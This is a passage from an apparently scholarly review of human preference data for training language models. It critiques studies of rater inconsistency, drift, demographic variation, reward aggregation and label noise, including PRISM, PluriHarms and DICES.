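Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to question whether many ratings reflect preferences at all. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave what looked like random answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

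To look for similar behavior in AI ratings, the researchers searched two existing datasets for cases where the same person rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people score chatbots' responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. The researchers chose these datasets because more widely used ones rarely have the same person rate the same response twice.

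Software scored how similar two prompts were in meaning, with identical prompts scoring 1. The threshold for a near-repeat was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. A pair counted as inconsistent if the same person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent).

Neither figure measures self-consistency alone. In PRISM, the prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the responses were identical in only 65. The other 71 pairs don't show that raters disagreed with themselves, because raters can correctly give different scores to different responses.

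An appendix to the paper reports 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same 0.9 threshold, 55 percent of them inconsistent, but the paper doesn't explain why the main analysis has only 683. The average gap of 23.7 points reported in the main text fits the larger set better. If 80 percent of the 683 gaps were below 15 points, the others would have to average at least 58. The larger set probably consists mostly of different responses to the same message, since PRISM's participants scored several responses to each message. That would also explain why the 55 percent rate hardly changes with the similarity threshold.

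PluriHarms does not repeat any request exactly. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of these pairs equivalent. In the other four, one request was more harmful. In one pair, for instance, one request asks how a school records students' grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps about them. The total of 240 inconsistencies includes about 106 cases in which a rater scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought a careful rater should.

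The three equivalent pairs are more useful:

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm scores | Raters with a gap over 15 | Raters with a gap over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 11% | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 37% | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 42% | 24% |

The two requests about an app have almost the same average score, so the large individual gaps go in both directions and would mostly cancel out across many raters. The reactor requests differ by 15 points on average, and one person scored them 100 and 0. Raters as a group found the wording about maximizing power output less alarming than the wording about ignoring alarms. If these two requests are equivalent, the wording created a shared bias that additional raters would not remove. But a single researcher decided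 which requests were equivalent, and the raters may have seen a real difference.

### The 44 identical cases

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs to the 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. The researchers read each case and sorted it into one of four classes:

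| Class | Interpretation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real preference but has to answer | 25 (57%) | A chatbot's reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 by one person |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and different considerations come to mind each time | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
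| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the response or misunderstood the task | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeats the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the issue but has not made up their mind | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the 57 percent doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Estimating that would also require the number of identical pairs that people scored consistently, which the paper doesn't give.

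All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk fell into the non-attitude class. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that their classes capture something real. But their rule assigns a case to that class when the content gives people no plausible reason for a preference, so the result largely follows from the rule. Scores may also change because raters use the scale differently, even if their opinions stay the same. Someone might give an adequate greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it, and later give it 50 because nothing about it is especially good.

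Some of the 44 pairs may also be duplicate responses that a person scored side by side, rather than repeats over time. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions, but several of the prompts are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as thanks for advice about investing, which few people would type word for word twice. After the opening message, PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model at each turn, and these could be identical. A large gap between two side-by-side scores would still be strange, but it wouldn't show that the person's judgment had changed over time. Checking which turn each rating came from would settle the question.

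### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency in PluriHarms doesn't average out as random error mostly would, because the more inconsistent raters also judged requests to be less harmful. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. According to the abstract, filtering out the most inconsistent raters moves average ratings by more than 13 points and flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

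For these results, the researchers measured inconsistency without using repeated items. They sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this variance by the variance expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from all that person's ratings. They treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences.

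However, prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose Ana and Ben each score five prompts about weapons and five about money. Ana gives every weapons prompt 100 and every money prompt 0. Ben gives 100 to the two weapons prompts that ask for instructions and 0 to everything else, including the three weapons prompts about military history. Ben is more lenient, averaging 20 to Ana's 50. His ratio for weapons is above 1, and hers is 0. By this measure Ben is less consistent, although both might repeat their scores exactly if asked again.

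Other results in the paper suggest that the ratio mostly reflects the prompts. In the statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variation in the ratio, while differences between raters account for only about a tenth.

A further problem is that scores near the ends of the scale have less room to differ. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can be as high as 50 for scores that average 50, but only 30 for scores that average 90. In the table above, the requests about Goldman Sachs had both the lowest scores and the fewest large gaps.

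Dividing by a rater's overall variance only partly corrects for this, because a strict rater reaches 100 in the most harmful themes first. Suppose a rater scores five prompts in a mild theme from 20 to 60 and five in a severe theme from 60 to 100, both in steps of 10. If the rater becomes 20 points stricter, with scores capped at 100, the average ratio falls by about 6 percent, but at 40 points stricter it rises by half. The cap can therefore make strictness correlate with apparent consistency, positively or negatively, even among raters who never change their minds. Simulating perfectly stable raters on the real prompts would show how much of the −0.65 comes from the scale.

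The effects of filtering also seem smaller than the abstract implies. The 13-point figure (13.19 before rounding) is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing either half changes the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

The paper doesn't show how the researchers calculated the 18.6 percent. In the appendix, they simulated majority votes by five raters at a time. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, which would be close to 18.6 percent if the simulation covered 150 prompts. In that case, removing the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on only about 11 percent of prompts. Removing the more lenient half of almost any pool would change some close votes, so these results don't show which half was right.

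### Inattention and noise models

A simpler explanation for scores like 10, 50 and 100 is that the rater wasn't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and who judge clear cases consistently. They also point out that inconsistency varies with wording and type of content. But they don't report separate rates for the attentive raters, and the pattern by content fits inattention fairly well. Small talk accounts for 18 of the 44 identical cases, and raters have little reason to concentrate on it.

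Critics could also argue that developers can handle the problem by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model for each rater's habits and each item's difficulty, and treating the remaining inconsistency as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but argue that different causes need different remedies. They think developers should discard or downweight non-attitudes, redesign questions whose wording sways people, and keep genuine differences of opinion. They add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean towards leniency.

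The point about leniency is weak, because a severity term like the one in the many-facet Rasch model describes this kind of rater. The argument about remedies is stronger, because no statistical model can recover a preference from an answer that never reflected one. But a developer has to identify those answers first, and the researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce the same pair of scores.

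Low self-consistency is not enough reason to discard a rating. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on, even though that person would make the same choice twice only 62.5 percent of the time. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency would produce better reward models.

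Collecting proper repeats would be fairly cheap. The paper recommends repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two ratings and preferably in another session. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. Those 500 repeats would measure the self-consistency of the whole pool with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The 15 to 20 repeats per rater that the paper describes as enough would give a standard error of about 10 points, too large to separate most careful raters from careless ones. Repeats also can't reveal a mistake that someone makes every time, such as always preferring an answer with links.

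### Four kinds of drift

A rater who changes an answer may be wavering at random or drifting steadily in one direction. Four common causes of drift leave different traces:

| Cause | What happens | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | People become less careful or more irritable as they work | The change builds up within a session and fades after a rest |
| Changed criteria | People revise their idea of what counts as good or bad | The change lasts across sessions, and the same people judge old items differently |
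| Turnover | New raters replace old ones | The average moves, but people who stay judge old items as before |
| Changed expectations | Better models raise the standard that people apply | Old responses get worse ratings from people who have since used better models |

A rater who becomes equally stricter towards all responses still gives the same preference labels, because the order in which they rank the responses doesn't change. A change in taste, such as growing impatience with long answers, does affect the labels.

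Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats to check their own judgments for drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* studies how often the phrase "rather than" appears in research papers on language technology. Two of them labeled 1,000 uses, mainly as annoying, legitimate or unsure, in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 items from early in each person's order appeared again later under new identifiers.

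On repeated items, one annotator gave the same label 76 percent of the time and the other 84 percent, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 74 percent of all items. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". Of the 160 repeats, five changed to "annoying" and four changed from it, so there was no sign of steady drift within a batch.

These repeats couldn't detect a change between the two batches because each item was repeated within the same batch. One annotator found 5.6 percent of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, with no clear trend within either. Fatigue should have built up within each batch, so changed criteria are a more likely cause. The researchers had analyzed the first batch before labeling the second, which may have made them more alert to annoying uses. But the batches contained different items, which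 could also explain the difference, and a test for a trend across the annotator's whole labeling order fell just short of statistical significance. Repeating some first-batch items in the second batch would have shown more clearly whether the annotator's criteria had changed.

Rating how annoying a phrase in a research paper is differs from rating how helpful a chatbot's reply is, so the percentages may not apply to chatbot ratings. The timing of repeats is still a problem, because a developer who repeats items only within a session can detect fatigue but will miss changes in raters' criteria over several weeks.

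Raters' criteria can shift when the responses change. Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that how common a category is can affect how readily people apply it, so Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some older papers, which contained few annoying uses, in their second batch. If chatbot raters show the same effect, they may start to call milder faults unacceptable as serious faults become rare.

Anthropic's 2022 project shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether ratings changed because of turnover or because raters' expectations changed. In its final phase, Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week for about five weeks, using new comparisons from crowdworkers. They thought their changing pool of workers had probably improved during that time. They warn that this makes it harder to judge how well the weekly updates worked, because the later models learned partly from later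 raters, who were perhaps better. Workers who had done the task many times may also have turned to more unusual conversations, since Anthropic discouraged repetition.

The same difficulty affects the Elo scores of some early models, which were closely bunched. In the Elo system, best known from chess, a model that leads another by 100 points wins 64 percent of comparisons. The researchers attributed the bunching mainly to the fact that they had stopped using top-p sampling, which limits a model to its more probable next words, but thought new or more demanding raters might also have contributed.

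Either change in the raters could have brought the scores closer together. Suppose workers who are used to better models find both responses poor in a quarter of comparisons and choose at random. A win rate of 64 percent would then fall to 60.5 percent, and a 100-point lead would shrink to 74 points. Careless new workers who chose at random as often would produce the same result. To tell which change was responsible, Anthropic could have kept a fixed set of old response pairs and shown them to both long-serving and new workers.

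### The rater-state hypothesis

Working conditions could also cause drift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation and that are slow to move on to anything else. The strain could come from distressing conversations in the preference work itself or carry over from other jobs, such as labeling violent content.

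This hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data from preference raters. Their evidence comes mainly from content moderation, where researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain. They acknowledge that nobody has established how often preference raters work under similar conditions, or whether strain changes their choices.

They calculate what would happen if strain did affect ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of labels come from strained raters and that strain makes these raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. That response's share of all labels would then rise by 3 points. If the two responses would otherwise have been equally popular, the comforting one would win 53 percent of the time, which a reward model would convert into a score advantage of about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same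 conditions would not remove this advantage.

Strain that affects a whole team would also make the shift harder to measure. Suppose 1,000 raters work in teams of 200, and judgments within each team have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 raters then provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the true correlation among preference raters is unknown.

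They also say their hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable over time once researchers had allowed for changes in topics, models and instructions, or if raters showed no drift within sessions. Their central prediction is that a preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires records of who rated what and when, which developers rarely publish.

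The proposed pilot study instead compares how finished models respond to distressing and neutral prompts. This is a much weaker test because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recognize, a company may have deliberately trained its model to be warm towards people in distress. Repeated ratings would test the hypothesis more directly. A developer could have raters judge a set of comparisons, randomly assign each rater to read either distressing or ordinary conversations, and then have all of them judge the original comparisons again. If the hypothesis is correct, the raters who read the distressing conversations should shift more towards comforting responses.

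## Whether other raters would have rated differently

A rater who never changes an answer can still have unusual opinions. If a developer had sent the same responses to people of another age, country or outlook, the labels might have been different, and repeated ratings from the original raters wouldn't reveal this. The risk is greater when fewer people supply the labels and when opinions vary more across the population.

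### Who the raters were

Nineteen of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent.

Anthropic's 2022 pool was very different, with about 80 percent of its data coming from US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Bai and colleagues had also tried international workers, but spot checks suggested that their work was of considerably lower quality. In a survey, 82 percent of 115 general workers described themselves as white, as did 68 percent of 28 "select" workers, who received the high-priority tasks. None of these select workers was over 54.

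The two pools judged different responses, so their labels can't show whether the pools would have agreed. Within OpenAI's pool, the reward models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by contractors whose labels they were trained on, and only slightly fewer, 69.6 percent, of those made by new contractors. Replacing some contractors with others from the same pool would therefore probably have changed little. But OpenAI's screening had probably already excluded some people with different tastes.

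A headcount overstates the variety of opinion in a dataset when a few people do most of the work. The effective number of raters corrects for this:

effective number = 1 / Σ(share²)

A rater's share is the fraction of all labels they supplied. If ten raters each supply a tenth of the labels, the effective number of raters is 10. If one supplies 91 percent and the other nine supply 1 percent each, the effective number is 1.2.

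When about 20 workers had supplied roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's data, the effective number was at most 1 / (20 × 0.04²), or about 31. It would have been that high if each of the 20 had supplied 4 percent and the remaining data had come from a very large number of people with negligible shares. If five of the 20 had supplied half of the group's data, the effective number would have been at most 23.

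The select group, which Anthropic used throughout the rest of the project, had around 30 workers. About half came from Mechanical Turk, and they usually supplied 80 to 85 percent of the group's weekly comparisons. The group's effective number of workers was therefore at most 20 to 22.

When the effective number of raters is this small, chance can have a large effect on the labels. Suppose half of all people always choose short answers and the other half always choose long ones. In a randomly chosen pool with an effective number of 31 raters, the share of labels favoring short answers has a standard error of 9 percentage points. That share could easily be 59 percent, which would lead a Bradley–Terry reward model to give short answers a score advantage of 0.36.

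### Safety ratings in DICES

To measure how much people differ, researchers need many ratings of the same responses. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) collected them for conversations from Google's LaMDA project in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers.

The larger of the two DICES datasets has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in the United States and India. The smaller has 350 conversations, all rated by each of 123 Americans. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They had aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, but 49 of the remaining 104 raters belonged to Generation Z, the youngest of the three age groups.

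Raters said whether each conversation contained harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political opinions or violations of certain policies. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability of any ethnic group, but White raters most often gave the same answer as the rest of their group. Multiracial raters did so least often. The two measures may have ranked the groups differently because only inter-rater reliability corrects for agreement by chance.

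Later analyses of DICES seem to disagree about how much group membership matters:

- *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tests whether polarized ratings can be attributed to groups of raters. It finds a statistically significant link with ethnicity in all but one of its datasets, and with gender in the larger DICES dataset. The effect of age varies between datasets.
- *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) compares seven statistical models and concludes that ethnicity, gender and age matter mostly in combination, and that their influence also depends on how harmful the conversation is.
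- *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of only 0.24 for DICES and calls the demographic signal weak. A dataset of toxicity ratings had similarly low agreement, at 0.27, but a strong demographic signal.

These findings are compatible, because the smaller dataset alone has 36,400 sets of ratings, enough for even a slight difference between groups to be statistically significant. A low alpha with a weak demographic signal suggests that most of the disagreement is between people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Both figures may be somewhat too low, because the analysis counts 123 ratings per conversation and so seems to include the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed.

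Five ethnic groups, two genders and three age groups divide the 104 raters into 30 combinations, with an average of three or four people in each. One unusual person can therefore strongly affect the estimate for a combination, although multilevel models like those in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* limit this by pulling estimates for small groups towards the average.

An alpha of 0.24 also means that a small panel's average ratings depend heavily on who is recruited. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five raters has a reliability of about 0.61, and the average of 104 has one of 0.97. A new set of 104 people from the same population would produce nearly the same averages, but a new panel of five, the size Google used for LaMDA, often would not.

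### Groups and individuals in PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison of group and individual differences in harm ratings. Its 100 raters, all recruited in the United States, judged the same 150 requests, most of them borderline cases. The researchers also recorded 10 demographic characteristics, such as education and political affiliation, and 21 psychological measures, which they condensed into three.

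Features of the requests, such as whether they involved child harm or crime, explained 27.3 percent of the variation in ratings. The raters' traits explained 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent when the model also included combinations of traits. People who used social media more or had seen more toxic content online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not significantly predict ratings on their own.

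Even the small figures for traits may be too high. Every rater judged every request, so a trait on its own can only explain why some people gave higher ratings on average, which is a difference in severity. With 100 raters, 13 traits unrelated to the ratings would still explain about 13 percent of the differences in severity by chance. If severity accounted for 15 percent of all variation, as in the earlier invented example for generalizability theory, those traits would explain about 2 percent of the total, close to the published 2.3 percent.

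The significance tests have a related weakness. The statistical model for traits allowed for differences between requests but not for unexplained differences between raters, so it treated one person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about the effect of that person's education or politics.

Language models predicted a person's ratings more accurately when they saw that person's ratings of other requests than when they saw the average ratings of all participants. Li and colleagues gave the models 100 requests with ratings and asked them to predict people's ratings of the other 50. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by 25.4 points on the 100-point scale when it saw the averages, and by 19.6 points when it saw the person's own ratings. Other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba also did better with the person's own ratings.

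Li and colleagues take the gain as evidence that personalized methods capture how individuals weigh different harms. But a person's earlier ratings also reflect how strict that person is and how often they use the ends of the scale. Researchers could adjust the average ratings for each person's severity and compare the predictions again to see how much of the gain came from differences in values.

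*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) provides contrary evidence. For each of many everyday scenarios, ten people chose the better of two actions, and the share who chose the action displaying a given trait was about the same across demographic groups. However, two groups can have the same overall share while choosing differently in individual scenarios. The raters were also mostly American and British.

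### Preferences across countries

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, covers a wider population. About 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored their responses. The conversations were about values, controversial subjects, or anything the participant chose.

This variety makes it hard to compare the raters. Each participant wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has a single rater. If Brazilians and Britons score a model differently, they may have different tastes or may have asked it about different things. *MixDPO* (2026), which tests a training method on PRISM, analyzes subgroups by conversation type as well as by age, gender, education and employment. Only the American and British samples are demographically balanced, and about 99 percent of the comparisons are in English.

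Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, avoided this problem by writing the requests themselves. The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose the best of four responses to each of 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing.

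For most requests, the responses differed along one of two dimensions from research on cultural values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression. On the first dimension, the researchers scored a traditional response 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1, then averaged the scores of the responses each person chose. They scored the second dimension the same way.

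The two dimensions explain large differences between countries in the World Values Survey, but here scores varied widely within each of the five countries and had similar distributions across them. The researchers suggest that everyday requests bring out fewer national differences than questions about God or abortion.

Some of that variation must be due to chance. Each person saw about 14 requests on the two dimensions, or about seven on each if the dimensions were equally common. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the fourth response, a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Americans chose that response 61 percent of the time, so an average American has about three scored choices on each dimension. If every American picked at random among the other three responses, their averages would still have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. Comparing people's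 scores on two halves of the requests would show how much of the spread reflects lasting differences between people.

Countries did differ in how often people chose the default answer:

| Country | Share of choices for the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Random choices would give 25 percent. Llama writing poor Hindi can't explain the Indian figure, because professional translators produced the Hindi versions from English and half the Indian participants read English. Indian participants may have liked the default answer less, or more of them may have chosen carelessly.

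Zhang and colleagues also found that the choice of responses can hide differences between raters. Suppose one rater wants a religious answer to a message about bereavement and another wants a secular one. If all four answers are secular, their ratings can't show this difference. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, an average of 15 percent of the sets contained a traditional response. When they asked the model for four responses representing diverse values, 60 percent did.

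The researchers then fine-tuned models on PRISM's prompts, using GPT-4o to label the responses according to one chosen set of values. Models trained on ordinary responses barely moved towards those values, beating the original models in about half of comparisons. Models trained on deliberately varied responses won about 70 to 90 percent. A more representative pool of raters may therefore change little unless developers also give them more varied responses to choose from.

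The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. People made 65 comparisons on average, with a median of 67, so the work was probably spread much more evenly than at Anthropic. At least 10 people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare how individuals and groups rated the same responses. The paper lists 115 raters for Anthropic's dataset, but this is the number of general workers in Anthropic's survey, which also covered the 28 select workers.

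In OpenAI's collective alignment project, described in 2025, more than 1,000 people around the world ranked responses to requests involving contested values. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and reported that people largely agreed with the spec. It changed the spec in response to some of the disagreements. High overall agreement could still hide a group that usually disagreed, so such a survey is most informative when it reports results by group and by individual.

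### Different preferences or different readings

Groups can rate responses differently without wanting different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. This is a failure of measurement invariance. They argue that developers should respond by improving the question, and should consider personalized models only if people's values really differ.

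Suppose older raters give a response to a grieving user lower helpfulness scores than younger raters do. A developer could ask both groups whether the response offers comfort and whether it gives practical advice. If the groups agree on both questions, they disagree about how much each quality should count. The developer could then ask for an overall score with "helpful" defined as giving practical advice. If the gap disappears, the groups had interpreted "helpful" differently. If it remains, they probably have different preferences.

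The datasets above help somewhat with this. DICES divides safety into separate questions, and raters explained their choices in 44 percent of Community Alignment's comparisons. PluriHarms gives an example for each end of its scale, with a question about the weather at 0 and one about trafficking children at 100. The instructions tell people to use their own values in between, so a gap between two people's ratings of a borderline request could reflect different values or different ideas of what a score of 50 means.

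### How the mix of raters affects the reward

Suppose a user asks about a medical diagnosis. Response A is brief and uses technical terms, while response B explains each term. Sixty percent of raters know the terms, and A is worth 1 unit more to them than B. The other 40 percent can't follow A, so it is worth 3 units less to them than B.

If everyone picks the response they prefer, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But the average benefit of A over B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so B is better on average. Changing the mix of raters changes both figures:

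| Share of raters who prefer A | Reward advantage of A | Average benefit of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −1.8 |
| 50% | 0 | −1.0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.6 |

The reward model scores A higher if more than half of the raters prefer it, although A is better on average only if more than three-quarters do. A developer who recruited mostly people without medical knowledge would train a policy to explain the terms, and one who recruited mostly nurses would train it not to.

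The example assumes that people with a mild preference always choose the option they prefer. If each rater's choices instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group picks A 73 percent of the time and the second group only 5 percent. A then wins 46 percent of comparisons, and the reward model scores B slightly higher, by 0.17. Inconsistent choices therefore carry some information about how strongly people feel. But the effect soon levels off. If A were worth 30 units less than B to the second group, instead of 3, B's advantage would rise only to 0.25.

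In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as medical knowledge. They prove that when hidden context varies, a reward model trained on comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

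If raters compare every pair of responses equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

A Borda count depends on which other responses the raters saw. Suppose a third response, C, explains the terms less clearly than B. The 60 percent who know the terms prefer A to B and B to C, and the 40 percent who don't prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, for an average of 60 percent. B beats A 40 percent of the time and always beats C, for an average of 70 percent. The reward model now ranks B first, although most raters prefer A. A would rank first only if more than two-thirds of raters knew the terms, whereas just over half would be enough without C.

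Dropping weak preferences, as Anthropic did, also changes whose preferences the training data reflects. If the people who prefer A usually mark that preference at the weakest setting, most of their choices are dropped. That would move the reward closer to the average benefit in this example, but in others it could give a small group with strong opinions too much influence.

### Reweighting, distributions and juries

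The simplest remedy is to weight raters so that the pool matches the people who use the model. Each group's weight is its share of users divided by its share of raters. If specialists make up 80 percent of raters but 50 percent of users, their labels get a weight of 0.625 and everyone else's get 2.5. Weighting makes the estimates less precise. In this example, 100 weighted raters provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

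Reweighting can correct only for characteristics that the developer recorded and that the pool contains. Anthropic's select workers included no one over 54, so no reweighting could have represented that age group. Reweighting also has little effect when groups give similar ratings. If two groups' average harm ratings differ by 5 points, changing one group's share from 80 to 50 percent moves the overall average by 1.5 points. Evidence from DICES and PluriHarms suggests that most disagreement would remain after developers balanced the usual demographic groups.

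Another option is to train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell developed such a method and tested it on Anthropic's data, which mix labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. A wide range can indicate that raters judged a response by conflicting standards. When the researchers ranked responses by the low end of the predicted range, their models were less likely to prefer answers that complied with attempts to bypass safety training. In the medical example, ranking this way would count against response A, because some people would find it very unhelpful.

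A predicted range doesn't show who is at the low end or why, and a cautious rule based on it could let a small minority veto responses that most people value. Developers can instead model individual raters. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how particular people would label social media comments as toxic or not. Users specify a jury, such as one with a certain number of women or Black jurors, and the system predicts its verdict. When practitioners chose their own juries, the verdicts differed from those of a standard model on 14 percent of comments. The composition of the jury therefore matters, although the new verdicts were not necessarily better.

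Methods based on individual raters also require each rater's opinions to be stable. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for this stability before personalizing a reward model. The median PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons, which makes it hard to tell a lasting preference from a few careless choices.

None of these methods removes the need to decide whose ratings count. With reweighting, someone has to choose between current users, potential users and everyone the model might affect. With a jury, someone has to choose the jurors. A personalized model lets each user decide for themselves, which is reasonable for the length of an answer but less so for a request that could harm somebody else. Judging by average benefit requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which ordinary preference labels don't record.

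If a developer doesn't deliberately choose how to weight raters, each rater influences the model in proportion to the number of comparisons they completed, so those who had the most time or worked fastest have the most influence.

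## What happens when labels are corrupted on purpose

Agreement rates and repeated ratings measure how often labels are wrong or unstable, but not how much the errors damage a trained model. To measure that damage, researchers reverse a chosen share of a dataset's labels at random, train a model on the result, and compare it with one trained on the original labels. Because they know what share they reversed, they can also check the outcome against a simple calculation.

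### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A to response B, and chance then reverses each label with probability e. A label favors A if the rater preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or if the rater preferred B and the label flipped:

observed share for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed share − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

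As long as e is below 50 percent, the response that most people prefer still wins most of the labels, but its lead shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. The table shows this for 16 and 27 percent, the lower and upper estimates of the noise in InstructGPT's labels:

| | No flips | e = 0.16 | e = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the lead that remains | 100% | 68% | 46% |
| Observed share if 60% prefer A | 60% | 57% | 55% |
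| Bradley–Terry score gap in that case | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Observed share if 90% prefer A | 90% | 77% | 68% |
| Bradley–Terry score gap in that case | 2.20 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| Labels needed for the same precision | 1× | 2.2× | 4.7× |

The last row follows from the standard error of a share, which is about 0.5/√n for n labels when opinion is fairly evenly divided. Flipping a fraction e of the labels hardly changes the standard error, but it shrinks the lead that a developer is trying to detect. Reducing the standard error by the same factor takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. The multipliers are higher for lopsided preferences, at about 4 and 11 for a 90 percent share.

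Flipping labels also compresses strong preferences more than weak ones. With 27 percent noise, even a unanimous preference produces a score gap of 0.99, so a terrible answer scores only moderately lower than a good one. A developer who knew the noise rate e could undo this by solving the formula for p, but e can't be determined from single labels.

### Three experiments on a common scale

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth, so they knew the "right" answer to every comparison. A 770-million-parameter model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. The large model labeled the pairs, and the researchers corrupted some of the labels and trained the small model on the result.

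They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. They measured success by the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the large model scored the trained policy's response above the starting model's.

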